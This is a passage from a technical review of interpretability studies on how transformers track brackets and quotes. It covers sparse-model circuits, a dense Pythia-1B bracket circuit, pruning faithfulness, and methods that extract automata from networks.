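| Nested list, one long row | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | 1% | `]]` |
| Comment containing `[`, then a flat list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 91% | `]` |
| Nested list, 14 short rows | 15 | 100 | 0.15 | 89% | `]]` |

The head is wrong in the third and fourth rows. No other threshold would fix this, because the fourth row has the same average as the second. With a fixed threshold θ, the head accepts a list with two openers only if the text is shorter than 2/θ tokens, and rejects a list with one opener only if the text is longer than 1/θ, so it gets both right only when the text is between 1/θ and 2/θ tokens long. The sink widens this range slightly, because more tokens compete with it in a longer text, which lowers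 the threshold. In the invented example, the threshold falls from 0.15 at 10 tokens to 0.11 at 100, but the average falls tenfold.

The hand-written construction of Yao and colleagues removes the length from the same kind of average, but Gao and colleagues describe no such step.

Their description doesn't include closers either. They name only the embedding of `[` as a source for the three detector channels, and neither their account of the circuit nor their appendix on its redundant parts mentions a negative contribution from `]`. As described, the circuit measures how frequent openers are in the text, regardless of how channel 1249 is labeled.

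The last row of the table suggests why an average could be good enough for ordinary code. A matrix with short rows opens a new bracket every few tokens, so its average stays high however long it gets. A series of separate flat lists has fewer opening brackets per token. The frequency of opening brackets is thus a reasonable guide to nesting, even though it differs from depth.

As with the CodeLlama heads, a useful test would compare lines with equally many openers but different depths. `x = [7], [5, 3` needs `]` and `x = [7, [5, 3` needs `]]`, but a circuit that ignores closers computes the same average for both if the tokeniser splits them into equally many tokens. Gao and colleagues released the weights, so anyone could also check directly whether `]` and `],` write negative values to the three channels.

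### Long lists and brackets in comments

Gao and colleagues tested two predictions from the circuit. For the first, they put a comment with an unmatched bracket above a flat list:

```
# Don't get distracted: [
values = [5, 3, 11, 3, 12
```

Python ignores the comment, so the correct closer is `]`, but the model predicted `]]`. The paper presents this as a successful attack, gives no failure rate, and attributes the error to unmatched openers in particular. In the circuit as described, a matched pair such as `[ ]` in the comment should raise the average just as much. Only unmatched openers would matter if closers cancelled openers, so a comment with a matched pair would be a second test of whether closers subtract.

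The other prediction was that a long list would dilute the average. The team lengthened nested lists up to about 70 elements, and the unpruned model eventually switched from `]]` to `]`. The value of channel 1249 fell along with the probability of the correct token. This is stronger evidence for the averaging account than the circuit's small size, because the team predicted the failure from the circuit and then found it in the unpruned model.

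The size of the fall is less clear. In the published plot, the channel's activation ranges only from about 0.1 to 0.28, roughly a factor of three. An average over the list alone should fall much further as the list grows from a few elements to 70. Other code before the list or a constant contribution to the channel would slow the decline.

Gao and colleagues report that the attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar capability. They do not claim the same for the comment. The long-list result suggests that averaging is not specific to sparse training, and it fits Jiang's finding that first-layer heads in small dense transformers trained on brackets also averaged over the prefix.

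However, it doesn't establish that the dense models compute an average. In real code, a row of 70 numbers is probably more often a flat list than part of a nested one, so a model could learn to prefer `]` after a long row without averaging anything. Adding plain code before a short nested list could separate the two explanations, because it dilutes the average as much as extra elements do but leaves the row short. If a dense model still switched to `]`, averaging would be the better explanation.

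### Storing a quote type instead of a count

The team also traced how another sparse model predicts the matching quotation mark at the end of a string that opens with `("` or `('`. This circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it looks up a stored value rather than averaging.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer process the opening quote and together set two channels. The first is positive for either kind of quote, and the second is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. In layer 10, head 82 uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so at every later token the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

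The length of the string matters much less in the quote circuit, because its head gives ordinary tokens little weight, whereas head 125 gives them as much as it gives the brackets. The quote circuit's four main components have 41 edges, 9 of which belong to the circuit, so it is much better separated from the rest of its model than the bracket circuit is. Gao and colleagues say that they are "confident" about the quote circuit and "reasonably confident" about the bracket circuit.

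The quote circuit resembles the second layer of the small bracket models, which fetches the type of the matching opener. But quoted strings don't nest, so the model only has to store one type at a time. Even on general Python code, the channel that receives the copied type is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Something must therefore reset the channel when a string ends. The published circuit has no part that does this, and the task doesn't require one because it ends at the closing quote.

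One of the team's 20 tasks comes closer to tracking several bracket types. The model must choose between `:` and `,` depending on whether it is inside a dictionary or a list. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, but did not interpret the circuit for this task. The third of those circuits tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

### Bridges from sparse to dense models

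Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model with the same number of layers, and connected the two with bridges before every attention step and every MLP. Each bridge is a pair of maps, one that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and one that translates them back. They trained the bridges and the sparse model to make these translations accurate. They also trained them so that hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, give the same predictions as the dense model.

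A bridge allows an experimenter to change one readable channel in the sparse model, translate that change and apply it to the dense model. The team reported two such tests, both on a four-layer dense model:

- They gave it a double-quoted string and shifted the quote-type channel towards its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply.
- They gave it a line ending in `return True`, which a newline should follow, and shifted a channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

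These results show that the translated directions influence the dense model's output as expected. It is still unclear whether the dense model computes the quote type by the same steps, since training pushed the sparse model to produce activations the dense model could use.

Neither test involved bracket counting, so the only evidence that dense models average their brackets is the failure on long lists. To test this in the same way, one could take a sparse model bridged to a dense one, find the sparse model's counterpart of channel 1249, and shift that channel from its value in a flat list to its value in a nested list of the same length. If the dense model then preferred `]]`, it would at least contain a direction that acts like the sparse model's average.

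### Whether the pruned circuit is the model's own

Freezing a node at its average, or mean ablation, is a lenient way to show that the node is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing, a stricter standard, requires that irrelevant nodes be replaceable with any value they take on real text, and that values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard, and that in early tests even the first requirement was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

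The paper's result on long lists shows that "list depth" fails the requirement on interchangeable values. A nested list with 70 elements has the same depth as one with 3, but if an experimenter moved the value of channel 1249 from the long list to the short one, the model would presumably choose the wrong closer.

A follow-up, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), gives further reason for caution about pruning. Drori trained sparse models on simple English stories and again found smaller circuits than in a dense model on two tasks, with a weaker result on a third. Drori then used pruning to search for a circuit that there was no reason to expect in the model. The circuit had to predict the word after a clause about a person, choosing "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over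 95% accuracy. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", had about 10 nodes.

In one of Drori's examples, a head in the full model attended strongly from the last word to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly and still picked out the name, because the remaining values were close to zero at all other words. Gao and colleagues describe head 125 in the same way, as attending evenly over a value that is active at only a few tokens. Pruning can evidently create this pattern where the full model attends more selectively.

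The bracket circuit is more credible than Drori's examples for several reasons. Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of individual nodes by patching, and the failure on long lists occurred in the unpruned model. Drori mostly set deleted nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits than freezing them at their average, but notes that freezing might have been more faithful. None of Drori's experiments covered a bracket task. Measuring head 125's attention in the full model, on both short and long lists, would settle whether the head averages.

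Drori also ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts on a task where the model chooses "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. All the pruning examples named one man and one woman. Many of the 77 runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model got 81% of those cases right. A bracket circuit could fail in the same way if its pruning prompts always had the same length or never contained an earlier closed list.

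Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero in a sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, and they tested the rule on new text. About 15% of the sampled nonzero weights had a rule that was reliable on new text, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m. A fairer comparison is between Drori's sparse and dense models, which share an architecture and training text and had rates of 9.6% and 1.5%. All the sampled weights came from MLP layers, but the bracket circuit averages and thresholds in attention heads.

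Most of what the sparse models compute is still unexplained, as OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges in less exact terms. The method is also hard to extend to larger models. Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an equally capable dense model, and they have struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For a model the size of Pythia-1B, researchers still have to work with the dense weights.

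## A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues traced bracket matching in Pythia-1B, a dense model, from the input tokens to the choice of closing bracket. They assigned 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs to five stages, then tested which directions in the residual stream carry information about open brackets. Their strings contain up to four bracket types, so a counter cannot solve the task, although it could in the CodeLlama studies.

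### The task and the model's errors

Each input is the prefix `Brackets:` followed by a random string from Dyck(2, 10) or Dyck(4, 16). Every bracket has a space before it and is its own token, which avoids the merged tokens found in real code. When an opener and a closer are both legal, the generator writes an opener with probability 0.45.

The experimenters scored the model only where the next token is a closer. Closer accuracy is the share of these positions where the correct closer is the most likely token in the whole vocabulary. The contrast is the logit difference between the correct closer and one randomly chosen wrong closer. On four-type strings, the model's top predictions at 5,475 positions were as follows:

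| Most likely next token | Share of positions |
|---|---|
| The correct closer | 59.5% |
| A wrong closer | 6.0% |
| An opener | 31.0% |
| Another token | 3.5% |

Openers make up 77% of the errors, but many of them are reasonable predictions, because an opener was legal at 89% of the scored positions and the prompt contains no instruction to close the open brackets. Among the four closers alone, the correct one ranks first at 86.0% of positions.

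A rule that always closes the type of the latest opener, even if that opener is already closed, also does fairly well on these strings. The generator closes a new bracket immediately with probability 0.55, so about 55% of closers directly follow their matching opener, and the rule gets all of these right. If the types are random, it also gets a quarter of the others right by luck, for a total of about 66%. Pythia-1B does much better. Even if it makes no mistakes on closers that directly follow their opener, it must rank the correct closer first in about 69% of the others, where guessing would give 25%.

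### Finding the components and their stages

Ji and colleagues identified candidate components for the circuit using strings with two bracket types. They zeroed the output of each of the 144 components in turn. They also started from an ablated model and restored components one by one until 80% of the original contrast had returned.

They assigned roles to components using attention patterns, probes and each component's direct contribution to the logits. They also used path patching, which tests whether one component depends on an earlier one by replacing the earlier component's output only in the later component's input.

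| Stage | Components | Matching step in a stack algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encode the token | MLP of layer 0, all eight heads of layer 0 | Read the bracket's type and whether it opens or closes |
| 2. Update the stack | MLPs of layers 1 to 5, heads L1H1, L2H1 and L2H5 | Push an opener's type, or pop at a closer |
| 3. Read the required type | Heads L7H2, L7H4, L7H5, L9H4 and L14H1 | Look at the top of the stack |
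| 4. Map the type to a closer | MLP of layer 11 | Turn `[` into `]`, and so on |
| 5. Shape the prediction | MLPs of layers 13 to 15 | Output the next token |

The circuit's membership is not sharply defined. At the end of training, the restoring procedure needed only 13 components to reach 80% of the contrast, half as many as the 26 in the circuit. In later tests, the experimenters treated eleven heads as writing the answer. Seven of these are outside the circuit, and L7H5 is in the circuit but not among the eleven.

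**Stage 1.** The heads and the MLP of a Pythia layer run in parallel, so both read the stream as it was before the layer:

stream ← stream + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

The first MLP therefore receives only the embedding of the current token, and its output is a fixed vector for each token. The eight heads beside it can add information about earlier brackets, but the model seems to use little of that information on these strings. Setting the heads' output to zero halves the contrast, from 3.56 to 1.78, but replacing it with its average at each position over many strings lowers the contrast by only 0.14.

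That average is the same for every string, so it can't show which brackets are open in a particular string. The heads seem mainly to supply later layers with a typical signal at each position. If Pythia-1B chooses the type of closing bracket using a count like the one in Jiang's small transformers, most of the counting probably happens in later layers.

Of the components in stage 2, only the three heads can move information between positions. A transformer must build a new record of the stack at each position from what lower layers computed at earlier positions, whereas a stack machine finishes its update at one token before starting on the next. "Push" and "pop" therefore refer to the result of the whole stage. The experiments test whether later predictions depend on what these components write, but they don't test individual pushes and pops.

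**Stages 3 to 5.** The reading heads attend to earlier openers and write their type into directions that favour one closer over the others. The layer 11 MLP strengthens this preference. On average, the last three MLPs reduce the preference for the correct closer, as some late MLPs in CodeLlama do. Removing the part of any one of these three MLPs' output that distinguishes between closers raises accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

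### A vector for every open bracket

The most detailed part of the study concerns how the residual stream represents the stack. Ji and colleagues numbered the slots of the stack from the bottom, so slot 1 holds the bracket that opened first. They then fitted the stream at each layer with a sum that has two vectors for every filled slot:

stack-dependent part of the stream = b + sum over filled slots i of (o_i + e_(i, type in slot i))

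The vector b is a constant. The occupancy vector o_i encodes that slot i holds a bracket of any type, and the type vector e encodes which type it is. The four type vectors of a slot sum to zero, so they encode only the differences between types.

Suppose a string begins with `( [`. At the third token, the fitted sum is

b + (o₁ + e₁,round) + (o₂ + e₂,square)

If the third token is `]`, the second slot is empty by the fourth token, and the sum is

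b + (o₁ + e₁,round)

The sum describes the stack just before the current token takes effect. At the third token, `]`, the sum still includes the square bracket that this token closes. To predict that `)` can come next, the model has to combine the sum with the current token.

Each slot needs one direction for occupancy and three for the types, because the fourth type vector follows from the other three. The experimenters fitted six slots, which gives 6 × 4 = 24 directions that they call the stack directions.

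Wen and colleagues' solution with even attention also produces a sum in which every open bracket contributes a vector for its type and depth. This resemblance is not independent evidence that Pythia-1B uses that solution, because the experimenters chose the additive form before fitting it. The fitted sum explains only 8.1% of the residual stream's total variance at layer 5, 8.8% at layer 10 and 13.1% at layer 15. A small share is expected because the stream carries a lot of other information, but it may also contain information about the stack that the sum doesn't capture.

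To study deeper stacks, they used fully nested strings with up to 15 open brackets. At layer 10, each slot's four type vectors form the corners of a tetrahedron. After rotation, its shape is nearly the same in every slot (similarity to slot 1 is at least 0.948), but its size grows, with type vectors about six times as large in slot 15 as in slot 1.

Fifteen slots with four directions each would need 60 directions if they shared none, but ten directions capture 95% of the total squared size of the fitted vectors. The large vectors of the upper slots dominate this measure, however. Slots that share directions can still record order if their vectors differ in size. For example, the square bracket would have the larger vector in `( [` and the smaller one in `[ (`. The top bracket would then be the easiest to read, which would help because the model has to close it first. But in fully nested strings,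 the highest slot also belongs to the most recent opener, so the larger vectors in higher slots may reflect how recent a bracket is rather than how high it is on the stack.

### Removing the stack directions and keeping only named ones

The researchers fitted the directions on one set of strings and tested them on 384 others, each with at most 48 brackets of four types. In the main test, they deleted the stack directions from the outputs of the eight components of stage 2. In another test, they deleted three answer directions from the outputs of eleven heads and four MLPs. These answer directions distinguish the four closing brackets in the unembedding matrix.

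| Directions removed | Closer accuracy | Share of contrast kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 100% |
| Stack directions | 14.8% | 37% |
| Equally many random directions, same components | 58.4–62.6% | 97–102% |
| Answer directions | 39.3% | 48% |
| Equally many random directions, same components | 60.4–61.8% | about 100% |

No single component accounts for the effect of the stack directions. Deleting them from the layer 3 MLP alone lowers accuracy by 18.7 points, but deleting them from the layer 1 MLP lowers it by 2.5 points, and deleting them from the layer 2 MLP raises it slightly.

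These results are good evidence that the model uses the directions, but accuracy fell to 14.8%, further than losing the stack alone should make it fall. In about 55% of cases, the closer directly follows its opener, so its type is already determined by the current token, which is not yet part of the fitted stack. If accuracy had held in these cases, overall accuracy would have stayed at about a third or more.

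The deletion must therefore also have damaged easy predictions. It may have changed the model's choice between opening and closing a bracket, since the occupancy vectors encode the depth. It may also have removed information about the current token, if the model stores the type of a new bracket along some of the same directions. Counting which tokens the model predicts in place of the correct closers would help separate these explanations.

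The random directions are a lenient control because they match the stack directions only in number. Pythia-1B's residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, so 24 random directions contain about 1.2% of its variance on average. The fitted sum alone explains 8.1% at layer 5. A stricter control would delete unrelated directions that carry as much of the components' output as the stack directions do.

The reverse test restricted ten MLPs and fourteen heads to writing along directions with a named meaning. It also replaced the eight heads of layer 0 with their averages at each position and let all other components run normally.

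| What the 24 components may write | Share of contrast kept |
|---|---|
| Narrow set: token, stack and answer directions (38) | 44.9% |
| Broad set: also position directions and the stack directions of several layers (70 to 190) | 76.3% |
| Broad set and 64 further directions per component | 91.9% |
| The largest directions of each output, without names (128 per MLP, 64 per head) | 90.3% |

The rise from 44.9% to 76.3% suggests that the stack code rotates from layer to layer, so one layer's directions are not enough, but part of the gain may come from the 32 position directions. This test is weaker than the removal test because a high score doesn't show that the experimenters' names for the directions are correct. In the last row, an unnamed set of about as many directions as the broad set keeps more of the contrast. Some of the information may also have passed through the more than 100 other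 components that ran unchanged. When a linear surrogate replaced the components, only 11.0% of the contrast remained, so linear steps alone seem unable to reproduce what they do.

### Reading the stack slot by slot

The experimenters also trained four linear probes to read the type of bracket in slots 1 to 4 from the residual stream at layer 5. Guessing among the four types would give 25% accuracy. A model may not use information that a probe can read, as *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* found in small models, so the experimenters separately tested whether this information affects predictions.

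| Slot, counted from the bottom | Intact model | Stack directions removed from the MLPs of layers 1–5 | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.4% | 45.2% | 79.2% |
| 2 | 60.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 3 | 56.9% | 37.1% | 56.0% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 20.5% | 49.0% |

The probes read all four slots well above chance but make many mistakes, and their accuracy falls from the bottom of the stack to the top. This is surprising because the upper slots had the larger type vectors in the fully nested strings. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, since the test strings had 7,605 positions with slot 1 filled but only 1,690 with slot 4 filled, and the strings used to fit the probes presumably had a similar imbalance. The contents of the bottom slot also stay the same for longer, which gives the model more positions at which to write them into the residual stream.

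The fall after deletion doesn't show that the information is gone, because the experimenters did not retrain the probes after the deletion. In Jiang's experiments, a newly trained probe usually recovered the depth after such a deletion, and a new probe here could show whether the slots can also be recovered. This deletion is larger, removing 24 directions at each of five layers, but those directions come from an additive fit that captures only part of what the residual stream contains.

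### How head L14H1 finds an opener

L14H1 is the last of the five reading heads. Deleting the three answer directions from its output lowers accuracy by 8.2 points, nearly as much as deleting them from the MLP of layer 11. But its strongest attention falls on the matching opener in only 17.6% of cases, while the second layer of the small bracket models put about 98% of its attention there.

The 17.6% figure weights every distance from 2 to 24 positions equally. This makes the task look harder than it usually is, because most matches in the test strings are short. The head still finds the matching opener far more often than it would by choosing at random among several dozen positions.

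The head can also be useful when it attends to a bracket other than the one that is still open. If an earlier `[` is already closed and another `[` is still open, copying the type of the closed one still favours `]`. Measuring how often the head's strongest attention falls on any opener of the correct type would show how much this helps.

Ji and colleagues tested whether the head finds the opener by its position or by its content. Each query or key in this model consists of 256 numbers. Before comparing queries with keys, the model rotates 64 of these numbers by an angle that depends on the token's position, so their part of the attention score depends on distance. It leaves the other 192 unrotated. The strongest attention fell on the matching opener in 15.3% of cases with only the unrotated numbers, compared with 0.04% with only the rotated ones, so the head relies mostly on content.

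A second test replaced the key at the matching opener with a key from another string that had a different type of opener at the same position. This changed the content but not the position. Over 6,212 swaps, the average attention weight on the matching opener fell from 0.183 to 0.063.

In the hand-written two-layer transformer, the query matches openers by their count, so changing only the bracket type would not affect the attention. If type caused the fall in Pythia-1B, the current position must already encode the required type before L14H1 runs, and the head would strengthen an answer that the model has already begun to form. The earlier reading heads and the MLP of layer 11 could supply that answer.

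However, the other string also had different brackets before the swapped position, so the new key may have encoded a different depth as well. Swapping in keys with the same depth but a different type, then keys with the same type but a different depth, would show which of the two the head's attention depends on.

### How the circuit changed during training

Pythia-1B has 154 public checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training, with one for every 1,000 steps and several from the first 512 steps. Ji and colleagues measured all 154 but fitted the stack code only at the last checkpoint.

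On strings with two bracket types, a linear probe at layer 2 of the untrained model explained 86% of the variance in depth. This is probably because attention in an untrained network is close to even, so a head's output is roughly an average over the prefix. Openers and closers have different random embeddings, so the average changes with the balance between them. A successful depth probe on the trained model is therefore not evidence that the model learned to track depth.

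The model did have to learn the distance to the matching opener. A probe could explain 3% of the variance in this distance before training, 56% at step 2,000 and 68% at the end of training. On strings with four bracket types, the figures were 23%, 64% and 59%. The distance depends on which earlier brackets are still open, so a simple average over the prefix does not provide it.

Individual heads gained and lost importance during training. The table shows how much the contrast on two-type strings drops when one head's output is set to zero. A negative number means the model does better without the head.

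| Head removed | Step 1,000 | Step 3,000 | Step 5,000 | Step 32,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L7H4 | 0.280 | −0.139 | 0.111 | −0.242 | −0.053 |
| L7H5 | −0.014 | 0.244 | 0.137 | −0.080 | −0.027 |
| L7H2 | −0.014 | 0.205 | 0.279 | 0.123 | 0.219 |

L7H4 matters most at training step 1,000, L7H5 at step 3,000, and L7H2 from step 5,000 onwards. By the end of training, removing L7H4 or L7H5 slightly improves the contrast, even though both belong to the stage that reads the required bracket type. Including them in the circuit must therefore be justified by other evidence, such as attention patterns or path patching.

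Ablating the eight heads of layer 0 one at a time can greatly understate their joint effect. At step 32,000, setting all eight to zero lowered the contrast on four-type strings by 2.80, but the drops from zeroing each head alone added up to only 0.08. At the end of training, the joint drop was 1.56 and the separate drops added up to 1.33. The heads had become much less interchangeable, although the intact model's contrast had barely changed, from 3.55 at step 32,000 to 3.54 at the end.

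The number of components needed to restore 80% of the contrast fell from 24 at step 1,000 to 13 at the end, with a small rise between steps 16,000 and 32,000.

Other circuits in the Pythia models also change in this way. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied a task where the model must name the correct one of two people. Different heads carried out the steps at different points in training, but the algorithm stayed the same. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked how Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Two heads controlled agreement early in training and a third controlled it later, while accuracy remained high throughout. At the end of training, 18 neurons and one head captured the main path from subject to verb.

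It is less clear whether the bracket algorithm stayed the same. Repeating the removal test at earlier checkpoints, with directions fitted at each checkpoint, would show whether the model already used a slot code when other heads were reading the type.

### Brackets in natural text

Ji and colleagues identified the circuit only on synthetic strings but checked parts of it on natural text. They recorded the model's predictions at 177 positions where a closing bracket was due, and deleted the stack or answer directions fitted on the synthetic strings.

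| Test text | Intact model | Stack directions removed | Answer directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket strings | 60.1% | 20.9% | 34.1% |
| Natural text | 83.6% | 58.2% | 76.8% |

The intact model does better on natural text than on the synthetic task, probably because the surrounding words show when to close a bracket and because deep nesting is rare. Removing the stack directions reduced the number of correct predictions from 148 to 103, so some of these directions seem to matter outside the synthetic task too. However, the comparison covers only 177 positions and doesn't test the removal of random directions as a control.

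Some components seem to work differently on natural text. Replacing the layer-0 heads' outputs with their averages at each position removed 12.8% of the contrast on natural text, compared with 3.9% on bracket strings, so the model depends more on the information these heads take from the specific text when that text is natural. The experimenters also made small random changes to the weights of L14H1 and measured how much the model's predictions shifted. When they passed on only the part of the head's altered output along the three answer directions, the shift was 67% as large on bracket strings but 5% as large on natural text, so most of the head's influence on natural text runs through other directions.

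The paper uses the circuit as a reference for its main subject, a theory linking a component's importance to how much the model's predictions change when that component's weights change slightly. At the final checkpoint, the rankings of the 144 components by importance and by this sensitivity have a correlation of 0.64 on bracket strings but only 0.16 on natural text.

A search for the circuit on real code could therefore select different components, especially where brackets appear in strings or share a token. All the results come from one training run of one model. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues compared ten runs of the smaller Pythia-410m that started from different random weights, and found that most of their agreement circuits shrank during training. Looking for the slot code in those ten runs could show whether it appears regularly or is peculiar to the Pythia-1B run.

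## Methods that extract automata or programs from transformers

The circuit studies relied on researchers to pick the prompts, choose the components and name what they found. Other methods extract a state machine or a short program from a trained network more or less automatically, so the experimenter's expectations have less influence on the result. None of the methods discussed here has extracted a bracket-tracking state machine from a model pretrained on text, but they show what tests such a result would have to pass.

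### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, worked with recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. They wanted a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every state and input symbol. Their method builds on L*, an algorithm that Angluin published in 1987, which asks two kinds of question:

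- Does the network accept this string?
- Does this proposed automaton agree with the network on all strings? If not, the answer must include a counterexample, a string on which they differ.

Two prefixes lead to the same state if the network gives both the same verdict whatever follows. L* can't try every continuation, so it compares prefixes on a short list of continuations and lengthens the list when a counterexample exposes a mistake. As an invented example, take a network that has learned Dyck(1, 2) perfectly:

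| Prefix | Nothing follows | `)` follows | `))` follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | accept | reject | reject |
| `(` | reject | accept | reject |
| `((` | reject | reject | accept |
| `)` | reject | reject | reject |

With only the first column, L* can distinguish only accepted from rejected prefixes. It treats `)` like `(`, so its first automaton accepts `))`. The network rejects that string, so L* adds the second column, which separates `(` from `)`. L* still treats `((` and `)` the same, so the next automaton rejects `(())`, which the network accepts. The third column separates them. The four rows then correspond to the four states of the correct automaton: depths 0, 1 and 2, and a state for strings that have already broken a rule. Without a depth limit, L* would keep adding states indefinitely.

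The question about all strings is the difficult one, and Weiss and colleagues answer it approximately, using a second, rougher automaton. They build it by dividing the recurrent network's state space into regions, starting with a single region, and following the network's updates from region to region. When the two automata classify a string differently, the researchers run the string through the network. If the network's output differs from the L* automaton's, the string is a counterexample. If it differs from the rougher automaton's, they split one region in two and search again.

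Every state in the final automaton is therefore based on strings that the network treats differently. But Weiss and colleagues point out that the two automata can agree with each other while both differ from the network. For some networks, the search also ran for a long time and built automata with more than 30,000 states, so they set a limit and kept the last automaton. Some networks with 100% accuracy on training and test data had not learned the intended language, and the method's counterexamples included strings that these networks misclassified.

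The automaton that L* extracts describes which strings a network accepts, but not how the network recognises them. The lookup of Yao and colleagues and the cancelling sum of Wen and colleagues can recognise the same bracket strings in different ways, and L* would return the same automaton for both. L* also lists the automaton's states one by one, which is impractical for a language such as Dyck(4, 16).

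### What to treat as a transformer's state

Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer has no state vector to divide into regions, so Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024) needed a substitute in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*. They trained encoders similar to BERT to accept or reject strings from formal languages. Each encoder reads a special marker together with the string, and a classifier uses the marker's final-layer vector to accept or reject the string. They treat this vector as the state, and the change in it when a symbol is appended to the string as a transition.

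A transformer encoder attends in both directions, so when a symbol is appended, it recomputes every position instead of deriving the new vector from the old one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their transitions simulate the transformer and do not describe how it works. Position is a further complication, because the same symbol enters the network as a different vector at each place in the string. Zhang and colleagues therefore approximate the transitions with a continuous state machine, which a recurrent layer can implement, and apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to that machine.

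*Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) objects that an automaton extracted from a recurrent stand-in describes the stand-in and not the transformer. It also argues that the stand-in is unnecessary, because a transformer that recognises a regular language must already simulate a state in some form.

This objection is convincing for the internal states, but it doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' measure of how often the automaton and the transformer agree on unseen strings, because that comparison involves the transformer directly. The strength of this evidence depends on the test strings. For example, only 42 of the 1,024 strings of ten round brackets are balanced, so an automaton that rejects every string agrees with a perfect classifier on 96% of them.

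For one attention layer, a recurrent description can be exact. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a recurrent network can compute the output of softmax attention for a given query by carrying two quantities along the text. One way to write the updates uses the weighted average f of the values so far and the logarithm g of their total weight. If the query gives token i the score s_i, then

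f_i = f_(i−1) + σ(s_i − g_(i−1)) × (v_i − f_(i−1))

g_i = log(exp(g_(i−1)) + exp(s_i))

where v_i is the token's value and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The difficulty is that the scores belong to one query. When the next token arrives with a different query, the calculation has to start again from the beginning of the text.

A counting head avoids this because its query is the same everywhere. All its scores are equal, so the update for the average becomes

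average_t = average_(t−1) + (v_t − average_(t−1))/t

with v_t = +1 for an opener and −1 for a closer. In the worked example of the two-layer construction, the average was 0.667 after six tokens. The closer at position 7 changes it to 0.667 + (−1 − 0.667)/7 = 0.429, as before. Together with the position t, this average is a counter. A head that looks up the matching opener uses a different query at each depth, so one running average is not enough for it.

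*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* then approximates the recurrent network with a weighted automaton, which updates a state vector by multiplying it by one matrix per symbol. The construction covers single-layer decoders. In deeper models the queries depend on the whole prefix, so it is much harder to determine what a recurrent version would need to store.

### Clusters tested against a process with known states

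Experimenters must choose which activations to treat as the state, and it helps to test that choice on a process whose true states and transitions are known, such as a hidden Markov model. At each step, a hidden Markov model is in a hidden state, emits a visible symbol with probabilities that depend on that state, and then moves to another state with fixed probabilities.

*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a process with four hidden states and six symbols. The models had no pretraining on text, and the task involved no brackets. The process had three versions, in which the symbols reveal the hidden state clearly, moderately or hardly at all. All 15 models, five per version, came within about 0.02 nats per token of the best possible loss.

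X sorted each model's activations into four clusters and used labelled calibration data to match the clusters to the true states. It then built a transition table by counting how often one cluster followed another on new sequences. The figures below are the average KL divergence between this table and the true one, which is 0 when they are identical. They come from the revised paper, which replaced the design and main results of the May 2026 version.

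| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled state labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the first row, a network with random weights gives almost the same table as the trained model, probably because it keeps different symbols distinct and the symbols nearly determine the state. Without this comparison, the first row would look like a success. Training clearly helps only in the second row, by 0.049 on average. Depth probes also did well on an untrained Pythia-1B.

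X also checked whether the clusters behave like states. In a true state machine, once the current state is known, knowing the previous one should not help predict the next. In the clearest version, knowing the current cluster lowered the average prediction loss for the next cluster from 1.371 to 1.266, and also knowing the previous cluster lowered it slightly more, to 1.256. Four states are therefore a good but incomplete description of that version.

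Two interventions then tested whether the clusters matter to the model. In one, X replaced an activation with the average activation of a chosen cluster and measured how far the model's output was from the correct output for that state:

| How clearly symbols reveal the state | No replacement | Average of the right cluster | Average of a wrong cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.785 | 0.323 | 0.938 |
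| Moderately | 0.385 | 0.188 | 0.394 |
| Hardly | 0.0393 | 0.0223 | 0.0228 |

The choice of cluster matters in the first two versions but not in the third, where either replacement helps about equally. The other intervention swapped in real activations from other sequences instead of an artificial average. Activations from a different cluster changed the output more than those from the same cluster, by 0.227, 0.072 and 0.002 in the three versions.

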